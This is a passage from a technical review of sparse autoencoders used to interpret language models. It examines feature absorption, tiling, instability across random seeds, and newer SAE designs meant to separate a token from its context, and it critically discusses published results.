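For SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, Zhang and colleagues found absorption rates of at most 7.8%. But when L0 was below about 50, the letter features in these SAEs covered only 9% to 70% of the words beginning with their letter, and no other single feature covered the rest. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of dictionaries and ranked this type of SAE worst for absorption. Their measure includes partial and shared absorption and sets no minimum contribution, which probably explains the disagreement. Both papers found that absorption grows with width, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and that a higher L0 reduces it.

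Small differences in these scores may mean little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that SAEBench's general quality measures were noisier than researchers had assumed, but the audit left out the absorption score because it tests for one specific fault.

### Gaps with other causes

A letter feature can also miss a word because the model itself represents the letter weakly in that word. Zhang and colleagues' B features often missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". The probe still classified 84 of the missed verbs correctly, but another feature had absorbed the letter in only one of those 84.

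Absorption's contribution depends heavily on the SAE. In the wider TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less, it accounted for 50% to 71% of the tokens that the letter features missed. Across all 36 SAEs, it accounted for only 19% of the tokens missed by the narrowest feature that covered most of a letter.

The absorbing features are often less specific than a feature for "short". In one 4,000-feature SAE, the main S feature missed 682 of the test tokens that start with S. One feature absorbed 306 of them. It responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with S.

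Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two features, neither of which contains the other. They report that 99.99% of absorbing features have this relation to the letter feature. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an absorbing feature is by definition active where the letter feature is inactive. Stronger evidence is that, in the SAEs with the most absorption, about half the tokens that activate these features don't start with the letter. The derivation with nested properties therefore explains the incentive for absorption in the simplest case, but in many real cases the features only partly overlap.

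The letter features are also active on tokens that don't start with their letter. The feature for B tends to be active on "getBean" and "listBox", and more generally these features respond to a letter near the start of a token. None of the 36 SAEs had a single feature that matched a letter exactly, although a probe could read the first letter from the same activations with about 96% accuracy. The absence of a clean general feature from a catalogue is therefore poor evidence that the model has no general direction.

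In TopK SAEs, some of the missing signal is present before the selection step. With 20 features active per token, the letter features had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific feature fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. The encoder had often detected the letter, but 20 other features had higher scores.

### What a gap in "the" would mean

Suppose a catalogue has a general feature for "the" that is inactive in topology papers, where a variant is active instead. If the model has a separate direction for "the in topology" alongside a general "the" direction, the two are nested, because "the in topology" always implies "the", and the SAE has an incentive to absorb the general direction into the variant. If the model only adds its "the" direction to its topology direction, a composite feature can leave the same gap. The gap alone is not enough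 to distinguish these cases, and in both of them the model may use its general "the" direction in topology papers just as it does elsewhere.

The variant itself may supply the missing part. To test this, one could train a probe for "the" and multiply the variant's activation by the cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's. The similarity alone would be misleading, as the 0.12 for "short" shows. One could then remove the general component from the variant and check which predictions change. If the remainder still affects predictions of nouns that suit topology, the variant contributes something besides "the", although a topology direction could have the same effect.

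The same measurement would help explain why one feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary skipped the Arabic prefix "al-", which another feature covered. If the second feature supplies the usual amount of a general Arabic direction, the gap in the first is probably absorption. Absorption probably affects properties other than spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, also measured it for families of related concepts in GPT-2, and found less of it in a modified SAE than in an ordinary one.

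Absorption also makes a concept harder to switch off. In the 65,000-feature TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing features on average. Most were for words or word stems, often together with translations, such as "home" and "hogar". Turning off only the main letter feature would leave all of these in place.

Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter Gemma named by turning off one letter's feature and turning on another's. This worked better with the 16,000-feature SAEs than with the wider ones. Even where the average result was good, Gemma's answer switched completely to the new letter for some words and did not change at all for others. Absorption could explain the words where the answer didn't change, since a feature like the one for "short" would keep supplying the old letter.

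## Circles and random seeds: variants that the dictionary can create

When one feature absorbs part of another, both still correspond to something in the text, such as the letter S and the word "short". An SAE can also divide a quantity with no natural parts, such as an angle or a date, into several features. These features look like variants of one concept, but their number may depend on how many spare entries the dictionary has.

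### Covering a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1-penalised SAEs on points from a circle, which have no natural groups. As the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 24 features, each feature was active on a shorter arc. The loss kept falling slightly until dozens of features covered the circle.

The L1 penalty can explain the gain. Suppose n directions of length one are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A point between two directions needs some of each, and the total activation is larger when the gap is wider. Averaged over the circle, the smallest total that reconstructs every point exactly is

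tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Features | Angle between neighbours | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 1.01 |

A real encoder can only approximate these totals, in which each added feature helps a little, but less than the one before. The borders between the arcs don't correspond to anything in the data. The same was true of the borders created when Makelov and colleagues' SAEs split two round clouds of points.

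### When tiling crowds out rarer features

Covering a continuous range with many narrow features is called tiling. It would be harmless if it used only spare entries, but it can take entries away from rarer properties. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. Let p_i be the frequency of property i, n_i the number of features the SAE gives it, and L_i(n_i) the average loss on it. If the properties don't interfere with each other, the SAE should choose the numbers n_i that minimise

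Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where the n_i add up to the width N

For a property that is either present or absent, one feature lowers the loss from 1 to λ, and adding more features does not lower it further. If all properties are like this, the best dictionary has one feature for each of the N most common properties. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern for names in Claude 3 Sonnet.

A circle can keep taking up more dictionary entries. Suppose a circular property occurs as often as "the", on 4% of tokens, and λ is 0.1. By the formula above, going from 8 features to 24 reduces the loss by about 0.000012 per token for each added feature. A feature for a property that is either present or absent reduces the loss by 0.9 each time the property occurs. The SAE therefore reduces its loss more by adding features to the circle than by representing a property that occurs less than about once in 73,000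 tokens.

For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common property has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n features reduce the loss on a property in proportion to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of properties with at least one feature grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many properties. In one simulation, the most common property was continuous and each of the others was either present or absent. When β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million features covered 3 million properties, because nearly all the remaining features represented the continuous one.

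Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. Their strongest evidence against it comes from data in which the property also varied in strength, so that points lay at different distances from the centre. On these data, the SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because the encoder measures only how far a point extends along a feature's weights. A point of strength 1 in the direction of the weights gives the same result as a point of strength 2 at 60° to them, so no threshold can limit the feature to a narrow arc. The team tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but TopK SAEs might still tile such data, because they rank features against each other and doubling a point's strength hardly changes the ranking.

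The team also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Closely packed features would have neighbours with a cosine similarity near 1. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a neighbour above 0.97, but in the one dictionary the team examined, none of those neighbours fired in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but the check would miss coarser tiling, since even with 24 features evenly spaced on a circle, the similarity between neighbours is just under 0.97.

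The paper's estimate of α is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, firing frequency falls as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and the paper takes this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in the paper's own formula that exponent is 1 + α, so α would be negative and the dictionary would use its features for rare properties rather than for tiling. Firing frequencies are also doubtful evidence for α, because tiling would itself change them.

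### Years and weekdays

Language models represent some quantities along curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found smooth shapes for days, colours, temperatures and other quantities. When they moved an activation vector gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, so later layers respond to the positions in between.

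The team trained five types of SAE on this layer. The SAEs spread each shape over a partly redundant set of features, larger than the few needed to span it. Most of the features were active on a limited part of the range and overlapped with their neighbours. When the quantity was the year, most SAEs also had features for the decade and for the final digit, the latter each active on every tenth year. An SAE can therefore divide a range in more than one way, and some of the divisions follow how people write the quantity.

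*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break a line of text, the model tracks the character count as a position along a curve. Families of features divide this curve into sections.

Features that share a curve can be hard to find in a catalogue. In Bhalla and colleagues' test on colours, days and temperatures, cosine similarity between directions failed to group the right features. Statistics on which features fire together or avoid firing together worked much better. A list of nearest neighbours like Neuronpedia's could therefore miss much of a tiled range.

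### If subject matter varies by degrees

Not every matter of degree leads to tiling. If a text's technicality only changed how far the activation vector extended in one direction, a single feature with a varying activation could represent it. Tiling requires the vector to turn. Suppose the model represents "the" in a text between physics and mathematics as

"the" + cos θ · physics + sin θ · mathematics

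where the three directions are at right angles and θ runs from 0° for pure physics to 90° for pure mathematics. At 45°, separate features for the three parts have a total activation of 2.41, while one feature pointing straight at the sum needs only 1.41. A wide dictionary could thus gain a feature for "the" in mathematical physics, and later others on either side of it, although the model has no such category. The variants at 0° and 45° would have a cosine similarity of 0.85, and they would promote somewhat different nouns because their mixtures differ.

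The number of variants for "the" would then depend partly on the width of the dictionary and partly on how common the word is. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the best number of features for a continuous property is proportional to p^(1/(1+β)). With β = 0.05, a word 100 times as common as another would have about 80 times as many variants, even if the language model treated both words alike. But common words would also have more variants if the language model had a separate unit for each subject.

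Plotting the activations of two neighbouring variants on passages that range from physics to mathematics would be more informative than counting variants. If the variants are pieces of a continuous range that the SAE has divided up, one should activate less as the other activates more, and the changeover may occur at a different point in a retrained SAE.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

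When Bricken and colleagues compared two models, both the model and the SAE differed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, retrained only the SAE and found that its features depend heavily on the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by directions both produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, where each SAE had about 32,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000.

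One of the unshared features is a context variant of "the" that responds to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal language. Its label predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other SAE responds to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two have an average similarity of only 0.27. A variant with a good label therefore may not reappear when the SAE is retrained.

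Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using the same data in the same order. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a match, a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%.

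About half the features were stable and a tenth unstable, but the shares depend on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The variants of "the" in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries come from the most stable type of sparse autoencoder, though those dictionaries are much wider relative to their layer. Qwen-Scope uses TopK, the least stable type compared here.

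The two studies disagree about the effect of dictionary width. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 small as the width quadrupled, but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Their matching rule lets several features match the same counterpart and ignores the encoder, so a wider dictionary offers more chances of a match.

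Unstable features contribute little individually. The team removed sets of stable features from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features), but their larger number more than made up for this. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

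Stable and unstable features also have different kinds of labels. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable features respond to words that begin with "wr" or contain "cran", while typical stable ones respond to "no longer" or to the names of languages. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

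It is unclear whether variants of "the" are stable or unstable. The four GPT-2 small features whose labels mention "the" but not its context fire on 0.06% to 0.23% of tokens, which is closer to the average for unstable features. But there are about five times as many stable features as unstable ones, so many stable features must also fire rarely.

### Different borders in the same region

Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that unstable features span, meaning all the vectors that can be made by combining their directions. The main directions of one SAE's subspace captured a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the subspace is large, with an effective size of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Stronger evidence comes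 from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE, which worked about equally well on another, with F1 scores of around 0.7.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a similar result for features that fire on a large share of tokens. When they removed the subspace of those features from the activations and retrained SAEs, the new SAEs formed few features of this kind. The original SAE had evidently been responding to something in that subspace.

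Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the instability in artificial data with 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true directions, 80 were unrestricted and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of features can reconstruct the same vectors in a crowded plane, so the seed determines which set the SAE learns. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

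Their matching rule can also fail to detect that the borders between features have moved. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°. If eight features cover a circle and a second SAE places its eight halfway between them, each feature is 22.5° from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.92. All eight therefore count as returning, even though every border has moved. (The features in the artificial plane matched less often than this reasoning predicts, so they probably also contained parts of other directions.) Variants of "the" have similar directions, so a variant for physics in one SAE could match a variant for engineering in another.

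Comparing activations can reveal differences between features that comparing directions would miss. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together. They also developed a method that divides each feature's activity, measured by its mean squared activation, among the features of another SAE. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two SAEs each had a feature whose top words included "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 99% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second's activity. The two SAEs apparently grouped family words differently.

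For "the", one could check whether the variants from two SAEs span the same subspace, using random sets of features as a control, and then compare which texts activate each variant. If the two sets of variants share a subspace but group the texts differently, that would mean the model represents these contexts differently but the boundaries between the variants come from the SAE.

### More training text

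Instability might simply mean that the SAEs need more training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early on, but individual features took longer to match. These are the shares of features in Gemma 2 2B that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion:

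| Training vectors | ReLU with L1 penalty | BatchTopK, a variant of TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

A low reconstruction error is therefore no guarantee that a catalogue's features have settled. More data did not consistently reduce feature absorption either.

The experiment may not separate the amount of data from the length of training. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed. But they also say that they used each vector only once, in batches of 2,048, which would give the smallest run about a hundredth as many steps as the reference. The runs may also have shared their random starting weights, because in two of three published examples the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. If the runs did share them,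 the percentages don't include the effect of changing the seed and would probably be lower with different seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and the amount of training, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features was still rising slowly at the end. More training evidently makes many features stable, but some divisions remain arbitrary.

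Fewer entries can also help. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model. The share of live features that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features died during training, and in one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from having fewer features, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones.

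### Stable composites

A feature that appears with every random seed can still be a composite. In the table of SAE types, the SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most stable, even though that penalty always favours composites over separate features. Someone who judged Anders and colleagues' composites of colour and shape by their stability would have accepted the wrong dictionary.

Stability does show that a feature depends on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 small with random weights, few features were stable.

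In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a reason to expect base features to return as well. A single word for a tree beside a pavement can't describe a tree in a field, so a vocabulary that must cover both scenes does better with separate words for tree and pavement. They prove that under certain assumptions, including the right number of active features, wider dictionaries keep the most common base features and add rarer ones. In tests on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features returned at every larger width, up to about 131,000. These vectors don't represent each token separately, so the result may not carry over to token-in-context features.

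The theory has an exception for properties that always occur together in the training text. No SAE can separate them, and retraining with more seeds would only produce the same combined feature again. "The" and physics sometimes occur apart, so training text that includes examples of them apart at least makes it possible to separate them.

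## Dictionaries designed to separate a token from its context

Training gives an ordinary SAE little incentive to represent "the" and physics with separate features, even when they occur separately in its training text, because one composite feature is sparser than two base features. Several newer designs change the encoder, the decoder or the loss to favour separate features, and each can help test whether an ordinary dictionary's variants are composites. If such a dictionary reconstructs the activations as well as an ordinary one, with as many active features per token but far fewer variants, the ordinary dictionary's variants were probably composites. If the reconstruction error rises wherever variants have disappeared, the model probably does something in those contexts that the simpler features can't reproduce.

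### Fifty words in forty contexts

Suppose a dictionary has to cover 50 common words in 40 subjects. It needs 50 × 40 = 2,000 entries if every combination has a separate feature, but only 50 + 40 = 90 if it uses base features, one for each word and one for each subject. A direction in GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers, so the 2,000 entries take about 1.5 million numbers and the 90 entries take about 69,000.

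To see whether 90 entries are enough, let v_wc be the average activation vector for word w in context c, and split it into three parts:

v_wc = a_w + b_c + r_wc

Here a_w depends only on the word, b_c depends only on the context, and r_wc is whatever their sum leaves out. If the variants are composites, every r_wc is close to zero. If the sum is inaccurate for 60 combinations, the dictionary can add an entry for each and still have only 150 entries. It uses fewer entries than a list of all 2,000 combinations unless at least 1,910 of them need their own correction.

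If the 2,000 vectors were unrelated, the best-fitting sums a_w + b_c would explain only about 4.5% of the variation among them, so a result near 100% would be strong evidence for composites. An intermediate result would be harder to interpret, because separate computations for the same word could also have directions with a common part.

The extra active feature puts base features at a disadvantage, so matching an ordinary dictionary's error at the same L0 is a stricter test than matching its error without also matching L0.

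### A free vector for every token

Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized SAEs remove this handicap. They store a learned vector t_w for every token in the vocabulary and add it to the reconstruction automatically:

x̂ = b + t_w + Σ f_i d_i

The current token can be read straight from the text, so t_w needs no encoder and doesn't count towards L0 or L1. If "the" and physics have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, the options for "the" in a physics paper are:

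| Dictionary | Active features | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, base features | "the", physics | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary, composite | "the in physics" | 1 | 1.41 |
| With a token lookup | physics | 1 | 1 |

With a lookup for the token, a composite feature for the token and its context no longer saves anything. Any variants of "the" that survived in such a dictionary would be better candidates for separate computations, although they could also be pieces of a continuous range. No one seems to have published a count of these surviving variants. The count would work best as a test in early layers. Because t_w is the same in every context, features would still have to correct the difference if a later layer represents the token more strongly in some contexts than in others.

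### Features that need two conditions

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, build each feature from two simpler detectors. Their KronSAE divides the dictionary into groups, each with m detectors of one kind and n of another. Every pairing gives one feature. If u_i and v_j are the responses of the two detectors, the feature's activation is

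f_ij = √(u_i v_j) if both responses are positive, and 0 otherwise

This works like a logical AND. Responses of 4 and 1 give an activation of 2, while responses of 4 and −1 leave the feature inactive. A single group of 90 detectors, 40 for subjects and 50 for words, could produce all 2,000 features in the example.

Only the encoder is compact in this way. The decoder still has 2,000 directions, and training can change each one independently. KronSAE therefore tests whether a few shared conditions can determine when the variants fire, but not whether their directions are sums.

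The cost depends on the type of SAE. These are the shares of the variation in the activations that each reconstruction explains:

| Active features | TopK | TopK with KronSAE encoder | JumpReLU | JumpReLU with KronSAE encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 79.0% |
| 50 | 83.7% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

In two of the three layers that Kurochkin and colleagues tested, KronSAE fully matched TopK's explained variation only when m was 1. A group then has one shared detector and n others, so every feature still has its own detector and the encoder is slightly larger than usual. When features did share detectors, cutting the encoder's computation by more than 40% lowered the explained variation by less than 1%.

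The learned detectors also don't appear to divide into words and subjects. One responds to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual ideas. Paired with a detector for comparisons, it gives a feature for "-like", and paired with one for regional descriptions, it gives a feature for geographical directions. A third pairing gives a feature for steroids and hormones, which no one would expect from either detector's label. The detectors generally had worse label scores than the features built from them. KronSAE seems to have learned a compact way to specify when features fire, closer to the dense code for coloured shapes than to separate units for colour and shape.

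On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features, KronSAE tended to have less feature absorption than TopK but about the same splitting score, so it apparently didn't reduce the number of variants. Its features were also tied to fewer different tokens.

KronSAE could still be used to test for sums by checking how well a_w + b_c fits the final directions within each group. Features that share a detector have similar directions, but some of that similarity may remain from the start of training, when each direction is set to the sum of its two detectors' weights. Sums can also fit small groups well by chance. In the 4 × 4 groups that the team analysed most closely, sums would explain about 44% of the variation among the 16 directions even if those directions were unrelated.

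### A decoder with interaction terms

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary encoder and give the decoder extra terms for pairs and triples of active features:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i + λ₂ Σ f_i f_j e_ij + λ₃ Σ f_i f_j f_k g_ijk

The vector e_ij is a correction for features i and j together, and g_ijk does the same for features i, j and k. Because the activations are multiplied, a correction is zero if any of its features is inactive. A dictionary with base features for "the" and physics could add the kind of interaction "Lagrangian" might need without using a third active feature. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

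A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features, far too many for each to have its own correction. In GPT-2 small, PolySAE builds every pair's correction from 64 shared directions, which adds only about 3% to the number of parameters. This design suits a model in which many pairs need similar corrections much better than one with thousands of unrelated exceptions.

If sums of features often failed, the extra terms should have reduced the reconstruction error. Koromilas and colleagues compared 12 pairs of dictionaries across four language models, all with 16,384 features and a target of 64 active per token. The error rose slightly in seven pairs, stayed the same in two and fell in three. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, it rose from 0.52 to 0.55. The two dictionaries in each pair also had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. The ordinary dictionaries may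 already have had composite features for the cases where a sum fails, or the extra terms may be hard to train. Either way, these errors are not evidence that interactions between features are widespread.

PolySAE concentrated information in fewer features. When a classifier could use only one feature, its average F1 score across six tasks on GPT-2 small was 67.1 with the ordinary TopK dictionary and 77.9 with PolySAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the score rose only from 67.7 to 68.4. If a dictionary splits a concept among several features, the classifier should gain more from using extra features. Going from one feature to five helped PolySAE less than its ordinary counterpart in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since PolySAE started higher. With five features on GPT-2 small, TopK scored about 82 and PolySAE about 85.

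Some of the learned interactions resemble a token in a context. In "Investing.com — Philippines stocks", PolySAE combined features for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investing, while the ordinary SAE had a general "-ing" feature. Another interaction combined "star" and "coffee" on the word "Starbucks". GPT-4o mini scored 70,000 pairs of features on how well their interaction matched the concept that the two features suggested, and 12% scored above 0.9.

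The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two features occurred together. A composite that exists only to reduce the number of active features should be most common for features that often occur together, so these interactions probably have another origin. They may reflect real computations in the model or be corrections that happened to reduce the error.

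Koromilas and colleagues also tested how the features affect GPT-2 small's output. For 27 concepts such as "Starbucks", they added the directions of two component features to the model's activations and checked how highly the model ranked the target word. With PolySAE's directions, the word rose in rank in 230 of 324 cases and fell in three. On average, PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. In one example, adding PolySAE's directions for Canada and oil made the model output the name of the Keystone XL pipeline. With the ordinary SAE's directions, the output was Trans Mountain, also a Canadian oil pipeline.

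The team added only d_i + d_j, without the interaction e_ij, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the model needs the interaction. If anything, it suggests that sums suffice, because adding the two directions was often enough to push the model towards the combined concept. A direct test would be to add e_ij as well and check whether the target word rises further.

### General features that must work alone

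Matryoshka SAEs change the loss to protect general features. They order the dictionary and require its first part to reconstruct the activations without the rest, then a longer part, and so on up to the full width:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Each x̂_m uses only the first m features. Suppose "the" is an early feature and "the in topology" is a late one, and the activation vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for the word and one for the subject. If the general feature fires, the early features reconstruct the word but not the subject, and the squared error is 1. If the variant has absorbed the general feature, so that the general feature doesn't fire, the early features reconstruct nothing and the error is 2. This extra error penalizes gaps in the general feature.

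But a complete feature for "the" wouldn't show where the variants come from. Like the narrow " P" feature, it might only capture what the activations at every "the" have in common, and it could do that whether or not the model has a separate unit for each subject.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, combine a similar loss with an explicit family structure. Each feature below the top level has one parent, and can be active only when its parent is:

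f*_child(x) = f_child(x) if f*_parent(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly. Some of the resulting families are sensible, such as a general feature that divides into company names and then into finer cases. Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time on average.

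A tree doesn't suit words and subjects well, though, because "the in physics" belongs under both "the" and physics but can have only one parent. If the 50 words in the example were parents and each had its own child for every subject, the dictionary would need 2,050 features. Placing all 90 base features at the top level would avoid this, but then the tree structure would have no effect on them. Bricken and colleagues' mathematical features had the same problem, because many narrow features were linked to two broad ones.

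Cao and colleagues also found that the usual way of linking parent and child features, which compares when they fire, can produce wrong links. One of their features responds to times such as "today" and "morning", but it is also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so this method made a political feature its child. They therefore also require the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept, as measured by a classifier trained to detect that concept.

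On GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 features and an L0 of 32 to 80, both Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than the other two. A general feature plus refinements can therefore replace some split features without raising the reconstruction error. The drawback was that more features never fired.

### Penalising similar directions

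C²R, from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, adds a penalty that applies directly to variants. For each feature i, it finds the feature j with the most similar direction and computes

penalty = average over i of ρ² (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero. The length ‖z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of the feature's squared activations over a batch of tokens.

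Jin and colleagues describe this as a penalty on similar features that are active together. The formula also applies to features that never fire on the same token, which includes most context variants. Suppose "the" occurs 100 times in a batch, half in physics and half in mathematics, and the activation is always 1. One feature for all 100 occurrences has a length of √100 = 10. Two variants have lengths of √50 each, which add up to 14.1. Training can lower the penalty by merging the variants or by making their directions less similar, which lowers ρ. If each variant combines "the" with a subject, moving the shared part into a general feature for "the" would make their directions less similar.

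Jin and colleagues provide the best comparison at matched settings. Each row is an average of five dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token:

| Type of SAE | Predictions preserved | Similarity to nearest feature | Absorption | Features per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.33 | 0.191 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.19 | 0.036 | 1.07 |
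| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.10 | 0.082 | 1.06 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.963 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 1.04 |

A score of 1 in the second column would mean that the reconstruction left the model's predictions unchanged. The average similarity between neighbouring features fell from 0.33 to 0.10 without lowering this score. This agrees with the quick test on a one-layer model, and it fits the variants being composites or arbitrary divisions better than it fits them being separate computations. But these are averages over a whole dictionary, and a few hundred variants of common words could behave differently without noticeably changing them.

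The splitting scores in the last column are not very informative. They count how many features a classifier needs to recognise the first letter of a word, averaged over 26 letters. A score of 1.04 means one extra feature across the whole alphabet, and 1.10 means two or three. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, and the test, like k-sparse probing, could miss many rare variants.

Doubling the penalty from its chosen strength lowered the similarity a little further but made the model's predictions noticeably worse. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. If the model did compute "the" separately in physics and mathematics, C²R could suppress those variants.

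### Averaging over a passage

Another way to separate a token from its context is to use the fact that context lasts longer. In "the Lagrangian of the system", the word changes at every step and the subject stays the same. A temporal SAE reserves part of its dictionary for information that neighbouring tokens share. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained one for comparison in which this part was a fifth of the features. It has to help reconstruct each token, and it also has a matching loss:

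−log [exp(s_ii / 0.1) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / 0.1)]

The similarity s_ij compares the reserved features at token i with those at the token just before token j. The loss is low when each token resembles its own predecessor more than the predecessors of other tokens. The full version averages this with the same comparison in the opposite direction. A physics feature would help lower the loss, but a feature for "the" would not, because the same word rarely occurs twice in a row.

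Wang and colleagues' own designs, published in September 2026, drop single tokens altogether. They average the activation vectors over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and train an SAE on the averages. If four of the 100 tokens in a physics passage are "the", and the model adds its word and subject directions, the average contains

1 × physics + 0.04 × "the"

In the average over a chunk, the subject has 25 times the weight of the word. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model processed separately, so details that don't carry over to that chunk are of little use.

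The team randomly sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary for layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B. A language model examined ten passages that strongly activated each feature and was not told which dictionary the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a stable meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation mark, was enough to explain them.

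| Dictionary | High-level features |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 17.2% |
| Temporal | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% |

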